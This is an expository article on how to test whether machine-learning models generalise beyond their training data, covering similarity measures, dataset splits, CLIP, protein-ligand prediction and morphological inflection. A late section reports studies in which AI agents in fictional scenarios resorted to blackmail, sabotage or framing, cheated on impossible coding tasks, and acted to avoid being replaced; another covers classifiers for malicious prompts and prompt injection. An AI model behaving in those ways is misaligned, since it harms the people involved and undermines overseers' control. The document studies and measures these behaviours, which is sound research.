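Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Its limitation is that it depends on what the network represents. In an invented example, each vector has three numbers, for how dog-like an image is, how cat-like it is and how much it looks like a drawing. Network A gives every drawing a 2 for the third number, and network B gives every drawing a 0.5.

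| Training image | Similarity to a dog sketch, network A | Similarity to a dog sketch, network B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Cat sketch | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The closest training image is the cat sketch when measured with network A's vectors and the dog photograph when measured with network B's. A tester who reports this kind of similarity should therefore say which network produced the vectors.

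### When two measures disagree

Lewis and colleagues also list the test question "who led the conquest of the incas in south america". The training set contains "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru", which has the same answer, Francisco Pizarro. Suppose the training set also contained the invented question "who led the conquest of the aztecs in mexico".

| Measure | Aztec question | Incan empire question |
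|---|---|---|
| Word changes needed | 3 | 8 |
| Shared runs of three words, out of 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Same answer as the test question | No | Yes |

Both word-based measures rate the Aztec question as closer to the test question, but a model that copied its answer would wrongly say Hernán Cortés. A tester who used either measure to remove repeated questions from the training data would remove the wrong one.

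Lewis and colleagues also ran two programs that find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compared words, and the other compared vectors from a trained network. On test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, that had a paraphrase in the training data, the word-based program was right 56.8% of the time. The vector-based program was right 69.4% of the time, so it was better at finding the repeats but still failed on about three in ten.

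The choice of measure should depend on the shortcut the tester wants to rule out. If a model could succeed by recognising a paraphrase, the measure has to detect paraphrases too. Having a person check a sample of the closest pairs also helps, because the cut-off can matter as much as the measure. According to *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, under one definition of a near-duplicate, nearly 14 million of the 80 million images would count as duplicates of 10,000 test images. The paper's own search removed about 24,000 images for one test set and 60,000 for another.

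### The SAGE score

Since each measure has a blind spot, *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson, 2025) combines three of them in its SAGE score. A network learns to compress each item into a few numbers, rebuild the item from those numbers and predict its label. For a new item, the three measures are the distance from its compressed form to the nearest training items, the error in rebuilding it, and the network's uncertainty about its label.

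They then work out what share of the training items had a more extreme value on each measure. The score is the geometric mean of the three shares:

SAGE = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃)^(1/3)

A low score means the item is unlike the training data. One very unusual value is enough to lower the score. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01 give a score of 0.13, whereas their ordinary average would be 0.30.

Schreyer and colleagues tested the score on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Blurred photographs were easier to rebuild than the originals, so rebuilding error alone would have made them look familiar. Confidence alone would also have failed, because the network assigned full confidence to images of pure coloured noise. The combined score averaged 0.441 on ordinary test digits and 0.075 on altered ones. Discarding everything that scored below 0.05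 raised a separate classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) on altered digits from 0.76 to 0.90.

This filtering left the classifier with fewer difficult images to classify, but did not make it generalise any better. The score is also less suitable for studying how accuracy depends on similarity, because one of its parts is a network's uncertainty. Images that confuse one classifier will often confuse another, whether or not they resemble the training data. The score also cannot detect a 5 that looks like a 2 when flipped, so Schreyer and colleagues removed such cases from their main analysis.

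### Why "inside or outside the training data" is a poor yardstick

Checking only whether a test item lies inside the region that the training items span is not a good substitute for these measures. That region is usually defined as the convex hull. For points on a line, the hull is everything between the smallest and the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. On this view, a model interpolates when the test item is inside the hull and extrapolates when it is outside.

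Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this distinction stops being useful when each item consists of many numbers. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if

N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the right-hand side is about 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

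The same thing happens with real data. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent an image, then used them to check how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Numbers kept per image | Handwritten digits | CIFAR | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

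These are ordinary test images from the same sources as the training images, and networks classify them well. Being outside the hull therefore does not make an item far from the training data in any useful sense, and a model can succeed there without learning a rule.

An item's distance outside the convex hull of the training data may still be informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional representation, but only by a limited distance. Theory also does not rule out success outside the hull. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for certain functions of infinitely many variables, a learner can extrapolate stably, although its error may shrink more slowly when it does.

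### Plotting accuracy against similarity

Once every test item has a similarity score, the tester can group the items into bands and plot accuracy for each band. In this invented example, two models take the same test of 1,000 items.

| Similarity to the closest training item | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 95% | 84% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 | 30% | 80% |
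| Below 0.4 | 30 | 10% | 70% |
| All items | 1,000 | 82.9% | 82.9% |

The averages are identical, but model A, like the 1986 past-tense network, is nearly useless on distant items. The bottom band has only 30 items, so the margin of error on model B's 70% is about 16 percentage points either way. A tester who plans to draw such a curve should collect extra distant items from the start.

Accuracy may fall as test items get further from the training data because the model has memorised that data, or because the distant items are harder for other reasons. One check is to remove the similar training items, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls. The other is to run a method that cannot benefit from the similarity and see whether its accuracy falls in the same way.

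### Repeated questions and repeated photographs

Lewis and colleagues examined three sets of factual questions whose makers had split them at random into training and test data. A search for identical questions would have found no overlap, but annotators found that between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training data. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

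They did not remove anything or retrain the models. They sorted the test questions into three groups and scored each group separately. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Program | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | Answer not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (consults Wikipedia) | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| T5-11B (answers from memory) | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
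| BART (answers from memory) | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copies the nearest training question's answer | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

BART did no better overall than copying, and almost never produced an answer that was not in its training set. T5-11B was the best of the four on repeated questions, but Fusion-in-Decoder was far ahead on new ones and still answered about a third of the questions in the last column correctly. Some of the fall probably has another cause, because Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to be in the last column.

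Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for repeated photographs in CIFAR-10 and the related set CIFAR-100. They trained a network on each set, used its vectors to find the closest training image for every test image, and had a person inspect the pairs in order of distance until 20 in a row were clearly different. They then replaced the duplicates in the test sets with new images and tested the same models again. The table gives the error rates for ResNet-110, one of the six networks they tested.

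| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images that were duplicates | 3.25% | 10% |
| Error on the original test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Error on images with a duplicate in training | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error after replacing the duplicates | 5.8% | 29.2% |

Across the six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The abstract's figure of 9% to 14% is the relative increase in errors. The ranking of the networks stayed the same, except that two swapped places on CIFAR-10.

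Even the small rise in errors on CIFAR-10 may overstate the effect of the duplicates, because the replacement images were probably harder than typical ones. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors after Barz and Denzler replaced about 325 images, so it got at least 16% of the new images wrong, compared with about 5% of the images that stayed. Duplicates mattered even less in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which reports that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely affected the results of an image model trained on 300 million images.

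### Removing similar images and retraining CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. It recognises sketches and paintings well. Researchers had used such images as out-of-distribution tests for models trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. But the web contains many drawings, so these images may not have been out-of-distribution for CLIP.

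Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first plotted CLIP's accuracy on test sketches against their similarity to its training data. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. They then found each sketch's closest match in ImageNet and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that match was. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million images.

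After the model was retrained from scratch, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on sketches. The 34-point difference along the curve therefore greatly overstates how much close matches contributed to the model's accuracy.

A 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues), reached a very different result. It found that after a similar pruning for six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or other renditions. The pruning had removed close matches to particular test images but left most renditions in place. The researchers therefore labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and built a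 training set of 57 million photographs. The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs held up. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The remaining 17.8% accuracy on renditions may owe something to renditions that the classifier missed, since the researchers set it to be correct for 98% of the images it labelled as photographs.

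The two experiments removed different things, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that the new result directly challenges the earlier one. Deleting close matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats and photographs of dogs in the training data, from which a model might work out what a sketched dog looks like. CLIP seems to do this quite well, but it does much worse when it has seen hardly any drawings. A tester who claims that a model "generalises to sketches" should therefore specify whether the training data lacked only close matches to the test sketches or nearly all drawings.

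### Predicting how drugs bind to proteins

Most drugs are small molecules, or ligands, that fit into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Developers usually train them on structures published before a certain date and test them on later ones. But Walters points out in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that laboratories often publish structures nearly identical to earlier ones.

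In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four models on Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoff. They calculated similarity by multiplying the overlap between two ligands' positions by the proportion of the pocket that matches, so a 90% overlap and a 30% pocket match give a similarity of 27%. Walters describes the models' success as falling almost linearly as similarity decreases.

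Whether a test item counts as new depends on how similarity is measured. Developers had often treated a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matched a training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below that threshold that had the same pocket and way of binding. By their own measure, 75% of the test ligands and 87% of the structures in an older benchmark were more than 50% similar to something in the training data.

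They also ran a conventional docking program, which fits a ligand into a fixed protein structure by physical scoring. Given the correct structure, it succeeded about equally often at every level of similarity, so the distant cases were not physically harder. A newer model, Boltz-2, had trained on two more years of structures. The extra data put more of the test items in the high-similarity bands but did not noticeably improve the model's success on distant ones, so its average score could have risen simply because more test items resembled its training data.

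The curve is based on few cases at the end furthest from the training data, and newer models may do better there. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page lists 76 items in the lowest similarity band and 477 in the highest. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports a 29% success rate for AlphaFold 3 on 90 ligands in the lowest band, and rates between 16% and 28% for three other models. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that its IsoDDE system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on these cases.

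*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that co-folding models can accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. Three models put about 91% of the ligands in the right area of the protein, compared with 80% for a docking program. But every case involved the same protein, Mac1, so the result covers only new ligands in one pocket.

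A related task is to predict how strongly a ligand binds. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found that 49% of the structures in a standard test had a close match in the usual training data. Averaging the binding strengths of the five most similar training structures gave a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values. The researchers removed about 12% of the training data, partly to eliminate these matches and partly to reduce repetition, and retrained three models. Pafnucy's score fell almost to the level of the averaging method. GenScore's fell much less, and the researchers' own model, GEMS, kept its high score.

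The filter may have made the test harder than it appears, because Graber and colleagues removed similar training structures only if their binding strengths were also close to the test structure's. A model that relies on similar cases was therefore left with misleading ones. The averaging method still reached 0.65 after filtering, so the training data remained quite informative about the test.

*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examines which kind of similarity matters for predicting binding strength. For the model Nesso-1, the correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.45 higher for protein families with more than 300 known structures than for families with only one. For a simple statistical model that never trained on the family being tested, the correlation was 0.08 lower for the families with more than 300 structures. Similarity between ligands showed no such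 pattern. On families with five structures or fewer, the simple model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1, so a tester who looked only at the overall correlation would have picked the wrong model for a new protein.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also found one steep fall in accuracy that had a simpler cause than memorisation. Given the protein sequence alone, Boltz-2 placed the ligand correctly for 66% of proteins from well-known families and 2% of those from families with a single structure. When they also gave it the sequences of related proteins, accuracy rose to 46% for the single-structure families and did not change for the well-known ones. The model had lacked an input it needed mainly for unfamiliar proteins, so a tester who finds a steep fall should check what inputs the model received before concluding that it cannot generalise.

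## Splitting existing data so that test items share less with training items

A tester can split an existing dataset so that closely related items, such as all the forms of one word or all the examples from one source, stay together in either the training set or the test set. The tester has to decide which items belong together, but doesn't need a measure of similarity. A random split scatters related items across both sets.

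The scattering is nearly complete when the dataset contains many members of each group. Suppose a word has n forms in the dataset, and each form has a probability p of landing in the training part. The chance that a test form has at least one other form of the same word in training is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

If a random split puts 70% of the data into training, the chance that a test item's word also appears in training in another form is 70% for a word with two forms and 97% for a word with four. For a German noun with all eight forms in its table (singular and plural in four cases), the chance is 99.98%. If the dataset has only one or two forms of each word, there may be little overlap even in a random split.

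### Keeping all forms of a word together

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inflection, the task behind the wug test. In the usual computer version, each item consists of a lemma (the dictionary form of a word), a grammatical category and the inflected form. The model receives the first two and must produce the third. A random split guarantees only that no complete item appears in both the training and test sets.

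Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2021), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, use the German noun *Kind* (child) to show how a related form in the training data can make a test item easier. The plural of *Kind* is *Kinder*, and the dative plural is *Kindern*. German plurals are hard to predict, but a model that saw *Kinder* in training only has to add the very regular -n to produce *Kindern*. A model that has never seen a plural of *Kind* might just as well guess *Kinden* or *Kinds*.

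Goldman and colleagues re-split the data for 90 languages from a 2020 competition so that all forms of a lemma fell on the same side of the split. They retrained three of the competition's four best systems and a simple network of their own. The new training sets were on average only 3.5% smaller, so a shortage of examples can hardly explain the results.

| System | Random split | Lemma split | Drop in points |
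|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin-02 | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| CULing | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Competition baseline | 90% | 53% | 37 |
| Goldman and colleagues' own network | 85% | 39% | 46 |

The average drop is 30 points across the three competition systems and the fourth network. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the three competition systems alone, but they lost about 25 points. The drop reached 95 points for some systems in languages with little data. It averaged about 10 points in well-resourced languages.

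The lemma split also revealed differences between the three competition systems. The best was 23 points ahead of the worst, whereas on the random split all three were within two points of each other, which gave little reason to prefer any of them.

Some of the accuracy is lost because some inflections are unpredictable. The plural of the German word *Kind* is *Kinder*, which can't be worked out from the singular alone, so the lemma split turns an easy item into one that even a perfect learner of German patterns might get wrong. But unpredictable words can't be the main explanation everywhere. Accuracy fell by only 23 points in the Germanic languages but by 39 in the Niger-Congo languages, a family that includes Swahili, whose inflection is highly regular.

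### New words and new grammatical categories

A lemma split controls whether the word is new, but the grammatical category can be new too. Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, separate the two with a small example. The training set contains only "seeing", the present participle of "see", and "sat", the past tense of "sit". There are then four types of test item:

| Test item | Lemma in training? | Category in training? |
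|---|---|---|
| see, past tense | Yes | Yes |
| eat, past tense | No | Yes |
| sit, non-finite form | Yes | No |
| run, third person singular present | No | No |

All four items are new in the weak sense that the training set doesn't contain the answer. A lemma split would test only "eat" and "run", and would not distinguish between them.

Kodner and colleagues tested three neural systems and one simpler program on Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. With their larger training sets, drawn at random, 96.2% of the test items had a category that also occurred in training. Accuracy was 80.0% on those items and 55.6% on the rest. If f is the share of items with a familiar category, the expected overall score is

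score = 80.0% · f + 55.6% · (1 − f)

At f = 0.962 this gives 79.1%, close to the 79.2% that Kodner and colleagues report. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar categories, the same systems would score 67.8%. The weakness barely affects the score on the random split because fewer than 4% of the test items involve unfamiliar categories.

Even 67.8% may be too high. It is only right if the two accuracies would stay the same in a more balanced test, and the 55.6% comes from the few unfamiliar categories that a random split left out of the training set. Kodner and colleagues also built test sets in which about half the items had an unfamiliar category. With the smaller training sets, the systems got 79.6% of the familiar items right and 31.1% of the unfamiliar ones. Across all their ways of sampling the data, the gap was close to 50 points.

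Even a learner that generalises well can show a gap of this kind if its training data lack the information it needs. The gap was largest in English, at 80 points with the larger training sets, but a learner that has never met an English past tense cannot know that it ends in -ed. Turkish is a fairer test because its words are built from a series of endings, roughly one for each grammatical feature, so a learner that knows the endings can often work out a category it has not seen. The gap in Turkish was still 52 points, and in Swahili, which is similarly regular, it was 39. Both gaps were larger than those in German and Arabic, where new categories are often harder to work out.

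Scores on the balanced tests also depended heavily on which categories were left out, so one careful split is not enough. When Kodner and colleagues repeated the split five times with the larger training sets, the best and worst scores differed by an average of 13 points, compared with 4 for ordinary random splits.

### Whether new words or new categories matter more

Kodner and colleagues found that accuracy on seen and unseen lemmas differed by less than 2 points on average, which seems to contradict the 30-point drop on the lemma split. They suggest that the splitting methods or the choice of systems may explain the disagreement, or that Goldman and colleagues may have changed the number of familiar categories without measuring it.

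The disagreement is also smaller than Kodner and colleagues make it sound. They contrast their result with a 95-point drop, which was the largest drop for any one system on any one language, not the average.

A third experiment points to a likelier explanation, which is how many different words the training set contains.

### Too few different words in training

In *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?*, Liu and Hulden (2022) compared two kinds of training set for a transformer. One kind had about 1,000 forms, with only one or two from each lemma. The other had every form of 100 lemmas, up to 7,600 forms in total. The test items were the same for both and included none of the 100 lemmas. The last column of the table shows the result after a repair they devised.

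| Language | About 1,000 forms of many lemmas | All forms of 100 lemmas | 100 lemmas plus 2,000 invented items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 75.6% | 5.7% | 68.5% |
| German | 70.8% | 9.0% | 62.6% |
| Spanish | 89.9% | 32.4% | 91.9% |
| Turkish | 88.1% | 32.2% | 70.3% |

The Finnish row is the most informative. Only 3% of the test lemmas occurred in the first training set, so nearly all of the model's 75.6% score must have come from unseen lemmas. After training on seven times as many forms, it scored 5.7%. The model could therefore usually handle unseen lemmas, but failed on them when it had trained on too few different lemmas.

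This explanation would reconcile the two earlier results. Kodner and colleagues mostly sampled from large collections, so their training forms probably came from many lemmas. Some of the competition data that Goldman and colleagues used covered very few lemmas. The Swahili training set had 3,374 forms from only 97 lemmas, and the Southern Sotho set had 26 lemmas. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the number of lemmas in Goldman and colleagues' data, but it fits the large losses in languages with little data.

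Liu and Hulden suspected that the model had not learned to copy unfamiliar stems. They added the uninflected test lemmas to the training data, with an instruction to copy them. Accuracy improved greatly, although the model had still seen no inflected forms of those words. So the model had learned a good deal about the endings, but poor copying had hidden this.

Liu and Hulden also tried invented words, because showing a model the test words defeats the purpose of the test. Their best method takes a real pair, such as *gleichen* and *gleichest*, and replaces the shared part with a made-up stem, giving pairs like *eizientsatin* and *eizientsatist*. In most languages, stems built from chunks of two to four letters worked better than stems built letter by letter. The invented pairs teach copying, but they also teach the model that an ending can attach to almost any stem, so the experiment with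 uninflected words is better evidence about copying.

A tester should report how many different lemmas the training set contains, as well as how many forms, as Liu and Hulden recommend. Keeping some test items with familiar lemmas also helps. Kodner and colleagues object that removing all such items, as Goldman and colleagues proposed, leaves nothing to compare the unseen lemmas with. If the training data include invented words, the tester also has to check any invented test word against them before treating it as new.

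### Leaving out a whole source

Examples from one source often share a format, a topic and a style. If the source predicts the right answer, a model can score well by recognising where an example came from.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, examined this in classifiers that flag malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or hostile instructions hidden in an email that an AI system reads. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from a language model's internal activity 96.6% of the time.

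Fomin's remedy was to leave out each dataset in turn, train on all the others and test on the one left out. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A classifier trained on the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.997 on ordinary test sets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means that the share of pairs of one positive and one negative example that the classifier ranked in the wrong order rose from about 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000.

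The ordinary test sets came from only six of the datasets, so cross-validation gives a fairer comparison. It splits the whole collection at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

| Language model the classifier reads | AUC, random five-part split | AUC, each dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
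| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four classifiers look equally good on the random split but differ by up to nine points on the stricter test. Part of the drop on the stricter test may be an artefact, because the second column pools scores from classifiers trained on different data, and those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points. On the Enron collection of ordinary business emails, the classifier's false alarm rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't.

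Two results suggest that the classifiers had learned more than how to recognise datasets, and Fomin does not claim otherwise. Accuracy also fell on datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, where knowing the source is not enough to classify a prompt. Removing 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale.

Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only good examples of one kind of attack. The score then falls because the model lacks knowledge as well as a shortcut, as happened when researchers removed nearly all drawings from CLIP's training data. If the tester collected several datasets that were made in the same way, leaving out one keeps similar ones in training, and the test will be too easy.

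### Safety training on data unlike the test

Companies face a similar problem when they train models to behave safely. If a test reveals harmful behaviour, the obvious remedy is to train the model on situations like those in the test. A better score on that test is then weak evidence about how the model behaves in other situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training on data similar to their test with training on dissimilar data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent, acting through software tools, in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time before any extra training.

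| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Harmful behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

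The advice conversations differ from the test because the user faces the dilemma instead of the model, and the model only has to talk. Training on them still matched the result of training on a dataset 28 times as large that imitated the test.

Kutasov and colleagues report that the two kinds of training differed more on a broader set of automated checks, which they had held out. Training on scenarios like the test improved behaviour on the test but did not reduce misaligned behaviour on these checks. Training on advice, which resembled the test less, improved behaviour on both, and the model trained this way did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

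The advice data's benefit also depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, harmful behaviour on the test was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the quality of the responses mattered at least as much.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found broad improvements with a different method, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

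On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its scores rose by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and fell by a statistically significant amount on three.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including some with no connection to health. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When they instead left out all health and science conversations, scores on health tests still rose.

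Another control used the same kind of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, so the conversation topics did not cause the gains. The tests differed from the training data in topic and format, but less in the trait they measured. For example, a model rewarded for honesty about medicine was still tested on honesty about code.

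Other training data have had weaker effects on test items that were less similar to them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment in which one model was trained on about 230,000 synthetic documents where AI systems choose to behave well, a second on documents where they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

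On multiple-choice questions used to create the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions taken from a textbook. In most of the chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. In tests where the models acted as agents, the averages for all three did not differ significantly. If OpenAI had used only the first set of questions, the training would have looked like a success.

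Training on documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour may generalise better. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first showed this with a deliberately ambiguous set of preferences about cheese. One model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both were then trained on the same cheese conversations. The first model went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The same training examples can therefore generalise differently depending on what the model learned before.

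Li and colleagues then used short conversations to train two models and tested them as agents in scenarios where they might be replaced.

| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Explanatory documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful behaviour. The test differs greatly from the training conversations in format, but it shares a topic, self-preservation, with the training documents. With much more training on conversations with reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate also came close to zero without the documents.

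A test that was once unlike the training data can become a poor measure of generalisation as developers work to improve their scores on it. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues searched newly written scenarios for harmful behaviour and still found it in models from several developers (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

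## Testing new combinations of known parts

Splitting data by word or by source puts unfamiliar parts into the test set. A tester can instead keep every part familiar and make only the combination new, as Dasgupta and colleagues did with their green circle. The tester then has to decide what counts as a part, and a 1998 dispute shows how much that decision matters.

### Marcus's training space

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) treats each input to a network as a list of features that are either on or off. The training space contains every input whose feature values each appear somewhere in the training data, even if that exact combination does not. Suppose a network trains on 101 and 011. The input 111 is inside the training space because a 1 has occurred in each of the three positions. The input 110 is outside it because the last digit was 1 in both training items.

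Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It had ten input units, ten output units and ten units in between. The training items were the 512 even numbers, which all end in 0. Given a string of ten 1s, the network returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of units and layers in between, or the order of the training items made no difference. The network could represent the right answers, since it mastered the task when Marcus trained it on all 1,024 numbers. People who saw a five-digit version of the even numbers consistently copied the final 1, although Marcus tested them only informally.

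The failure follows from the way training changes the connections. After each item, the standard method, back-propagation, changes the connection from unit *a* to unit *j* by

Δw = r · e_j · x_a

where r is the learning rate, e_j is the error signal at unit *j*, and x_a is the activity of unit *a*. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an error signal of 0.2, a connection from an active unit changes by 0.1 and a connection from an inactive unit does not change at all. The last input unit was off for every even number, so its connections kept their random starting values. The correct answer for the last output unit, meanwhile, was always 0. The formula for one output unit does not refer to the other output units, so the nine that had learned to copy their digits could not help the tenth.

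Marcus accepts that 0 is a reasonable answer, given that the last digit was never 1 in training, but objects that people generalise differently and that more experience does not make the network generalise as they do. Marcus first trained a network to copy all ten digits, then trained it to reverse their order using only even numbers. It did not learn to reverse odd numbers, although the copying task had included numbers ending in 1. People who learn that W X H becomes H X W have no trouble turning S O C into C O S.

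The argument applies to networks in which every connection learns separately. Marcus also considered a network that passes the digits one at a time through the same connection. It can copy any string, but Marcus regarded it as a symbolic copying procedure built out of network parts. Transformers, the design behind current language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text, so the copying example is weak evidence about them. They still have a separate vector for each token, so a token that never occurs in training causes the same problem as Cacioli's new nouns.

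### Elman's reply

Elman replied in the same year, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, that being blind to a feature one has never experienced is not a defect. People cannot see infrared light, and cats raised without horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to such stripes. Using a known word in a new position is a different ability, and Elman agreed that network models would have a serious problem if they lacked it.

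Elman tested new combinations with a network that reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. The training text was 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language. "Boy" occurred as a subject but never as an object. In this language only a human noun can follow "the girl talks to", so Elman checked whether the network would predict "boy" there. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, it predicted the other human nouns much more strongly than "boy". After 10,000 steps it predicted "boy" as well.

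Every word had its own input unit, so the network could not have relied on spelling. Elman's explanation is that "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", for example as the subject of "eat" but not of "terrify", whose subjects in this language are always animals. The network's internal activity for "boy" had therefore become similar to its activity for the other human nouns, and similar activity leads to similar predictions.

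With more training on the same sentences, the prediction of "boy" faded again. Elman sees this as appropriate, because a gap that persists in a large body of text is probably not an accident. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice", and they have to learn this from the absence of such sentences. Marcus had described the same behaviour as a flaw. A network trained on sentences about John, Susan and Mary predicted Susan and Mary equally after "John" and the new verb "blickets". With further training on "John blickets Susan" alone, it predicted Mary less and less. A person who kept hearing that sentence would not come to think that "John blickets Mary" was bad English.

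Elman seems right that a test with an unseen feature does not measure the ability to combine familiar parts, so a tester should check that the model had a chance to learn each part in training. But the comparison with infrared does not fit Marcus's reversal experiment, where the network had already encountered the final 1 and still could not use it in a new task. The "boy" result also answers only part of the challenge. A network can predict "boy" after "talks to" just by treating it like other human nouns, which is a kind of analogy. Completing "a blicket is a ..." requires the network to produce the word "blicket" itself, and Marcus's network of the same type failed to do so.

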